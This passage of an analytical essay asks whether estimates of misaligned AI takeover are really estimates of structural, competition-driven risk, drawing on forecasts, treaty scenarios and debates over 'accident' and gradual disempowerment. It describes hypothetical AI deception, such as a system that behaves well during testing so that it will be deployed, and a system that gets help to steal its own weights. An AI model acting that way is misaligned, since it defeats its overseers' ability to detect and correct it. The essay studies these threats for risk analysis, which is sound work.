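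*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a prohibition that could last for decades, until people have developed adequate safeguards. By the paper's own account, this would give up useful AI capabilities, end the American lead and create some opportunities for authoritarian rule, though fewer than the current course does. An estimate limited to misaligned takeover would leave out all of these drawbacks.

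The amount of risk that coordination removes also depends on the terms of the agreement. In Gan's model, a common speed limit lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%, a drop of 69 points. If the limit can delay the labs by no more than 12 months, the chance falls only to 47%, a drop of 28 points. If just one of the three labs slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, the chance falls only to 57%, because its rivals slow down much less.

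A companion paper by Gan, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), compares pauses by one of two developers with pauses by both. A leader that starts six months ahead can pause alone for about 12 months before the follower overtakes it. The paper's mutual pauses last 24 or 36 months.

An agreement might even increase the number of rivals. At a 2023 workshop run by the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, participants put the chance of more than ten developers at the frontier in 2030 at 68% with limits on computing power and 51% without them. This was partly because the limits would stop the leaders from pulling ahead by buying more computers. The group that discussed this still thought the benefit of slower progress would outweigh any harm from a more crowded race (Aldred, 2023, *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways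 Workshop*).

The answer also depends on the estimate's end date. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* cites a distinction between excess cases, which would not have occurred by a certain time without the exposure, and etiologic cases, in which the exposure played a part. A race that brings a takeover forward from 2075 to 2065 adds to the risk of takeover by 2070, even though ending the race would only have delayed the takeover by ten years. A race that brings one forward from 2065 to 2055 plays just as large a part but adds nothing to that risk, because the takeover would have happened before 2070 anyway.

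### What forecasters have estimated

The most direct evidence would come from asking many forecasters to estimate the risk of takeover with and without a clearly defined treaty. Greenblatt's and Kokotajlo's conditional estimates are close to this, but they are the judgements of two people. Larger studies have covered other conditions or outcomes.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 study in which 272 experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts answered in three rounds and could revise their answers after seeing other people's reasons. They gave estimates for business as usual and for "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts by organisations and governments. With mitigations, the average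 estimate for AI misalignment fell by 8 points to 9%, and the one for competitive dynamics fell from 16.6% to 7%.

These two risks overlap. The study's definition of competitive dynamics includes races that make developers more likely to release unsafe systems, so a misaligned system released in a race could count under both headings. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance each, which adds up to at least 180%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn that catastrophes are probably correlated. They also acknowledge that experts may have imagined different mitigations, because they deliberately kept the description short.

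The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) varied the speed of AI progress instead. In May and June 2026, it asked experts for the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The experts' median forecast for such a catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. For 2050, the medians were 1% and 5%.

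Forecasters on both sides wrote that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. But AI in 2030 is also less capable in the slow scenario, where it is a capable assistant, than in the rapid scenario, where it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The fivefold difference therefore combines the effects of having more time and having weaker AI. Progress could also be slow because of technical obstacles, even if companies compete as hard as ever.

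The 2023 workshop included questions about specific policies. It had about 20 participants, some professional forecasters and some subject experts, and five or six of them answered a typical question. They gave a 90% chance that AI agents would improve themselves by rewriting the software around their language models, falling to 67% if governments restricted the interfaces through which those agents call a model. They gave a 16% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty by 2030 requiring openness about large training runs, but Aldred reports no estimate of the risk of takeover if the two countries signed one.

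Gan took the 75% chance of catastrophe in a race from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). According to Gan, the chance in that example falls to about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps that risk. Both numbers are one group's judgements, and the 40% doesn't depend on an agreement with China.

### Putting the assumption in the estimate

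Estimators could publish their assumptions about competition instead of trying to calculate its share of the risk. They would need to describe each set of competitive conditions, say how likely it is, and give the risk of takeover under it. The invented example below produces roughly Carlsmith's total.

| Conditions up to 2070 | Chance | Risk of takeover | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|
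| Rivals race without binding limits | 70% | 6.4% | 4.5 points |
| Countries regulate their own companies | 20% | 2.7% | 0.5 points |
| The main countries verify a slower pace | 10% | 1.0% | 0.1 points |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **5.1%** |

A reader who disagrees only about the politics can replace the second column and keep the technical judgements. For example, giving the race and the verified agreement 40% each would make the total 3.5%.

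Each row needs a baseline that specifies which countries and companies the rules bind, how long the rules last, and whether the risk includes what happens if they collapse. The estimator should also say whether the figure describes worlds where an agreement comes about by itself or the effect of bringing one about, because the two can differ.

To show how the technical and competitive causes interact, an estimator would need to split each row again by how hard alignment turns out to be. Readers could then calculate the overlap and decide how to divide it between the two causes. Estimates this detailed are rare. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) breaks the probability of an AI catastrophe into four components and adds that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had asked experts to estimate them.

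More detail has drawbacks. Forecasters may have little idea how a verified treaty would work in 2045, and a precise number could hide that. Saeri and colleagues kept their scenario vague partly because they feared specific figures would anchor the experts' answers. If governments never sign a treaty, nobody can check forecasts conditional on one.

Questions that will be answered sooner could help. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find events that would change their minds about the risk, and turned the interviews into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, depending on the answers. Forecasters could use the same method to estimate the risk of takeover if rival countries give each other's inspectors access to their data centres by 2030, and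 the risk if they don't. It would be clear within four years which estimate applied.

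## Are takeover estimates structural estimates under another label?

Some people who worry about AI think that most of the risk is structural. If they are right, a takeover estimate may be largely a forecast of what competition will lead companies and governments to do, even though it looks like a forecast about machines. The claim could mean three different things:

- Competition is one cause of takeover among several.
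- Competition is a necessary cause of most of the estimated risk, so most of the risk would disappear if competition did.
- Takeover by misaligned AI simply is a structural risk.

These need separate tests, because the evidence for the modest claim at the top of the list doesn't establish the other two.

### Krueger's objection to "accident"

David Krueger, an AI professor who has since founded Evitable, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, stated the structural view bluntly in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). He wrote that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, and compared it to climate change. He expects companies to deploy AI negligently, without accounting for the harm to everyone else. He thinks this happens by default with any technology that can do a lot of harm to outsiders, unless regulators prevent it.

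Krueger thinks the usual words, "misuse" and "accident", are both misleading. "Misuse" suggests that someone sets out to do harm and succeeds, but almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some extra risk to humanity in return for a large benefit to themselves. "Accident" suggests that nobody could have seen the harm coming, but some of the developers almost certainly did, and he doesn't consider a known side effect an accident.

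He doesn't deny that AI systems could escape human control, but he warns readers not to treat "structural" as a synonym for "not caused by out-of-control AI". He finds structural causes even in the scenarios of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is best known for his pessimism about the technical problem. In those scenarios, companies race each other and teams talk themselves into cutting corners.

This supports the idea that competition plays an important part in the arguments for takeover. But Krueger's "large majority" refers to all existential risk from AI, not just takeover, and he gives no figures. He also says that even someone who considers pure accidents more likely should talk about structural risk, because more people find it plausible and it is worrying enough by itself. That is a good reason to talk about structural risk, but it isn't evidence about how much of the probability depends on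 competition.

### Can an accident be somebody's fault?

Several people who share Krueger's concern about AI disagreed with him about the word "accident". Rohin Shah, who later led Google DeepMind's work on classifying these risks, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah thought "structural" was the word that excused people, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation did anything wrong. Krueger thought this was a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, and to overlook the incentives that push developers to be less careful.

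Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gave the example of a driver who shuts their eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and crashes into an IKEA. Most people would call that an accident and still blame the driver. The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident also assigned plenty of blame. Another commenter replied that road safety specialists are abandoning the word "accident" because it makes crashes sound like nobody's fault.

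Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute classifies an outcome by whether the developers intended it. If a would-be dictator builds an AI system to conquer the world and loses control of it, Bensinger would count that as an accident, because the dictator's plans don't affect what the system does next. He also thought that "recklessness" would be a poor replacement, because researchers who didn't feel reckless at work would conclude that the warning was meant for somebody else.

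Byrnes wanted to keep a distinction like this because newcomers often assume that a warning about extinction must be about somebody who wants to cause it. He finds this assumption very hard to dislodge.

Krueger asked whether "intended" covers only what developers seek or also what they can predict. A comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, the forum post by Clarke and Whittlestone, suggests borrowing a finer scale from the law. Applied to takeover, it looks like this:

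| Legal category | What the developer wanted or knew |
|---|---|
| Intent | It wanted its system to take over |
| Oblique intent | It knew a takeover would follow from something else it wanted |
| Recklessness | It knew there was a chance of a takeover |
| Negligence | It should have known there was a chance |
| Accident | Nobody could have expected it to know |

Krueger would reserve "accident" for the bottom row, while Bensinger and Byrnes would use it for most of the table. This disagreement is mainly about language and has almost no effect on takeover estimates. Carlsmith treats power-seeking as unintended even if the developer thought it quite likely, so his 5% covers at least the bottom three rows.

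The scale also measures how much blame a developer deserves, which is different from structure. A race can make a company reckless, by raising the risk it is willing to accept, or negligent, by cutting short the tests that would have revealed the risk. A company without rivals could also be either, so the degree of blame doesn't show how much competition contributed.

### Incentives behind almost everything

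Competition is clearly one cause among several in Carlsmith's estimate, since several of his premises depend partly on it. But competition is also a partial cause of many harms that nobody considers structural.

Clarke and Whittlestone point out that incentives can lie behind both accidents and misuse. For example, researchers who want to publish can spread a language model that somebody else then uses to produce misinformation. The misinformation is deliberate, but it also has a structural cause. In a later comment under the same post, its author wrote that when something goes wrong, the reason may be malice, incompetence or incentives, and is often a complicated mixture of all three. He had come to doubt that it was worth the confusion to sort risks by which of these was "mostly" responsible.

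If a harm counts as structural whenever an incentive helped cause it, nearly every harm is structural. Most burglaries would qualify, and so would a restaurant fire if the owner had put off repairing the cooker to save money. Calling takeover structural in this sense would be true, but it wouldn't distinguish takeover from burglary. A category limited to risks where structural causes are especially important would be more useful, though Clarke and Whittlestone warn that its boundaries would be vague.

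One reply to Krueger shows why people still want categories. A school shooting, a war and an actor mistaking a real gun for a prop all involve guns and have complicated causes. But they need different remedies, such as diplomacy to prevent wars and better safety procedures to prevent accidents on film sets. A category is useful if it helps people find the right remedy, so people who call the risk structural need to say how much of it would go away if the incentives changed.

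### Would most of the risk disappear?

Competition is a necessary cause of most of the risk if removing it would cut the risk by more than half. For Carlsmith's estimate of 5.1%, removing competition would have to lower the risk to below about 2.6%.

Whether it would fall that far depends on what replaces competition. In the previous section's invented example, a verified treaty lowered the total to 1.0%, while a monopoly lowered it only to 3.6%. Someone with those views would have to say that most of the risk depends on competition if the alternative is a treaty, but not if it is a monopoly. Kokotajlo's estimates also pass the test when the alternative is a treaty, since they fall from more than half in a race to about 15% under Plan A. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect most of the risk to remain under any arrangement that still allowed somebody to build superintelligence with today's methods.

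The hardest case for the structural claim is a takeover that happens to a careful developer with no rivals, because competition would have played no part in it. Suppose the developer spends years testing a system that behaves well only so that it will be deployed. The developer may have caught earlier systems lying and fixed the problem each time. Carlsmith compares this to catching children in a lie, which is poor preparation for dealing with adults much cleverer than oneself. A deceptive system would also have a reason to make its developers think they had solved the problem of deception.

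How often this would happen is a technical question. A forecaster who expects deception to be common, and hard to detect even with plenty of time, should expect a lot of the risk to remain even if competition ended. One who expects a few extra years of research to expose the deception can reasonably think that competition is necessary for most of the risk.

If companies competed as fiercely as they do now but alignment were easy, they would still rush, skimp on tests and release products early. Their systems would have ordinary faults, but none would try to take power from humanity, so there would be no misaligned takeover. If being a necessary cause were enough to make takeover estimates "really" about competition, it would also make them really about alignment, and with more justification, since every misaligned takeover requires misalignment and only some require a race.

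*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates two premises in the argument for takeover. The first is that people will soon deploy a wide range of misaligned agents. The second is that such agents would probably pursue some of their values far enough to disempower humanity permanently, if they succeeded. An AI system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, strictly speaking, but companies in a race could release any number of systems like it without causing a catastrophe. The second premise requires systems that place far too little importance on avoiding human disempowerment. Competition may explain why companies release systems before finding out whether they have such values, but it doesn't by itself explain why the systems have them.

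In the imaginary world without takeovers, though, alignment has to be both possible and cheap. *Alignment is not all you need*, a post on LessWrong, points out that companies under pressure to be first may not implement a known solution properly. If the solution doubled the cost of running a system, for instance, some companies would probably leave it out. Takeover would then be possible again, and competition would be the main reason. So the mirror image shows only that competition can't cause a misaligned takeover alone. Competition may still matter when alignment is difficult or expensive.

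### Is takeover itself a structural risk?

By the test that Shah and colleagues use, whether a takeover is structural depends on how close the other developers are.

If one company is three years ahead of everyone else when its system takes over, aligning that system would have prevented a takeover for several years, so the risk isn't structural. If five companies are a few weeks apart and all use the same flawed training method, aligning one company's system would probably have delayed a takeover by only a month, so the takeover is structural as well as a clear case of misalignment.

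A takeover estimate adds up the probabilities of both kinds of scenario, so the claim that takeover is a structural risk is too strong. It would be a fair description for someone who expects the leading companies to be very close together.

Shah and colleagues can accept the overlap because they group risks by remedy. Their example is a misaligned system that gets a criminal to help it steal its own weights. This is misuse as well as misalignment, and they recommend the remedies for both. For the five companies, that would mean trying both to align the systems and to change the incentives.

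Krueger's comparison with climate change describes the causes well, because polluters and AI developers both gain from actions that mostly harm other people. But in a takeover, the AI systems are working against the people who want to stop them, whereas carbon dioxide does not resist attempts to remove it. Carlsmith makes the same point about nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A risk with structural causes can therefore still need a technical defence.

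### Structural causes and structural outcomes

A catastrophe has structural causes if incentives led people to bring it about. It has a structural outcome if the disaster is the way the economy and institutions have come to work, and nobody has seized control of them. A takeover may have structural causes, but its outcome isn't structural, because particular AI systems have taken power.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas, Krueger and colleagues (2025) describe a catastrophe with a structural outcome. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. Consumer spending is about 70% of the American economy, and workers have been paid about 60% of the country's output for more than a century. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Voting and boycotts also give people some control, but people lose much of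 their bargaining power if AI can do their work.

Competition drives the process. A company that has people check its decisions loses business to one that lets AI systems decide. States have similar reasons to automate their administration and armed forces. Investments or state benefits might keep people rich for a while even as their influence shrinks, or people might eventually be unable to afford land and energy because AI-run businesses can pay more. None of this requires an AI system to plot against anyone. Kulveit and colleagues stress that each system could be doing exactly what its owner asked.

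The table shows how causes and outcomes can combine.

| | AI systems seize power | No AI system seizes power |
|---|---|---|
| **Competition is among the causes** | A company releases a poorly tested system to beat a rival, and the system takes over | Companies hand their decisions to obedient AI systems to keep up with rivals, until people have no influence left |
| **No competition is needed** | A system deceives a careful developer that has no rivals | A government that lives on taxes from AI companies no longer needs its citizens, and stops listening to them |

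Carlsmith's estimate covers only the left-hand column. In a footnote, he excludes scenarios that don't centre on misaligned power-seeking, such as those where AI gives power to the wrong people. He would include even a slow takeover in which many uncoordinated systems each gained a little power that nobody had meant them to have, but not one in which people voluntarily handed the same power to systems that never sought it. The two might be hard to tell apart in hindsight.

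An estimate of structural risk would cover the top row instead. Suppose, with invented figures, that takeover has a probability of 5%, and that 3 of those 5 points depend on competition. Suppose also that catastrophes in which no AI system seizes power add another 4%, and that 3 of those 4 points depend on competition. The risk that depends on competition is then 6%, which has only 3 points in common with the 5% for takeover, though the totals are similar. Using the takeover estimate to measure structural risk would leave out half of that risk and include 2 points that don't depend on competition.

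The 4% might be far too high. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that writers on gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out most of the human responses that would slow it down, such as political movements or conflict over who benefits from AI. Societies rarely slide towards disaster without serious opposition. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and AI-run security services to stop protests before they begin. Jedlička's objection seems strongest for the early stages, when employers and governments still need people.

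Jedlička's argument also matters for takeover estimates. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause major social upheaval before the technology arrives. Developers' incentives in ten years could therefore be very different from today's, and a forecaster who extrapolates the current race could be wrong in either direction.

### Counting one catastrophe twice

Lists of AI risks often put competition and loss of control side by side. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, sort catastrophic risks into four categories according to their source:

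- malicious use, where somebody wants to cause harm
- AI race, where competition pushes people to deploy unsafe systems or hand over control to them
- organisational risks, where complex systems and weak safety cultures lead to accidents
- rogue AIs, where people can't control systems more intelligent than they are

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* sorts the causes of catastrophe into intentional, environmental or structural, accidental, and internal. This is a sensible list of things to work on, but the categories don't describe separate catastrophes, since a company that releases an unsafe system because of a race may well be releasing a rogue AI.

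Hendrycks and colleagues' own examples show the overlap between the AI race and rogue AIs. They cite Microsoft's Bing chatbot under the AI race, because the company rushed its launch and it was threatening users within weeks, and again under rogue AIs, as evidence that AI is hard to control. Under the race, they also discuss a hypothetical in which military leaders accept a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI weapons because they think holding back would mean a 99% chance of losing a war. If the leaders did lose control, the result would be a rogue AI.

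Adding up probabilities from such a list would count some catastrophes twice. If someone gave the AI race 6% and rogue AIs 5%, and 4 percentage points of each covered the same events, the sum would be 11% but the probability of a catastrophe from either would be 7%.

Hendrycks and colleagues also think that if an existential catastrophe happens, the most likely reason will be that nobody managed to stop the race. This doesn't conflict with an estimate in which most catastrophes are takeovers, because their claim is about why a catastrophe happens and the estimate is about what happens in it. The two would conflict only if every catastrophe had to have a single cause.

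Putting takeover in a single category can hide its overlap with structural risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats loss of control as a malfunction, alongside invented facts and faulty code, according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. This avoids counting a takeover twice, but readers might not realise that competition could have contributed to the malfunction.

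A better method is to record each catastrophe once and describe it in several ways. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) does something similar. For example, it describes gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents, and leaves open which kind of entity causes it. A forecaster could describe takeovers this way and add whether competition was a necessary cause. The probabilities would still add up correctly, and readers could pick out every catastrophe that depended on competition.

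### What the label changes

The label influences who people expect to solve the problem. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their technical plan. If they classified every takeover as structural, they would have to drop the half of the plan that deals with misalignment, even though that work could prevent takeovers whatever the political situation. They also think technical work can help institutions. For instance, if developers can align a model to any target they choose, governments can require models to meet standards that are too loosely worded to write into software.

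Krueger and Byrnes disagreed about how much an agreement would need this kind of research. Byrnes thinks of alignment research as helping to write a manual for building advanced AI safely. Krueger thought that goal was extremely ambitious, and that countries could much more easily agree never to build such systems than to wait until they were safe. He has since described AI on the podcast For Humanity as a crisis of governance and public awareness as well as a technical problem. Byrnes doubted that a ban could last forever, and people would need the manual once it ended. He added that some ways of building AI may be safer than others, and that countries would want to know which ones to prohibit.

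They were partly talking about different agreements. A complete ban needs a definition of what countries may not build and a way to catch cheats. An agreement that allows systems once they are safe also needs a reliable test of safety, which nobody has yet. So the more a government wants to keep the benefits of advanced AI, the more its agreement depends on technical research.

Treating takeover as a purely technical problem is also dangerous, because a government might conclude that it should race ahead and put its best engineers on alignment. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that this overlooks how one country's racing makes its rival more likely to race. Winning the race wouldn't remove the other risks either. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, because a system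 that reliably does what its owner wants will also do so when the owner wants something terrible. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that much alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. If so, alignment research could lower the takeover estimate without making the world much safer.

An agreement designed only to prevent takeover could have the same limitation. If it let companies deploy any system that inspectors had found to be aligned, they could still replace human workers and decision-makers as quickly as they liked. Kulveit and colleagues suggest different rules, such as requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems can own, and taxing the revenue they generate. Each rule would reduce the profit from AI, so companies would have a reason to evade it, and a country that adopted the rules on its own could fall behind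 those that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, and say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.
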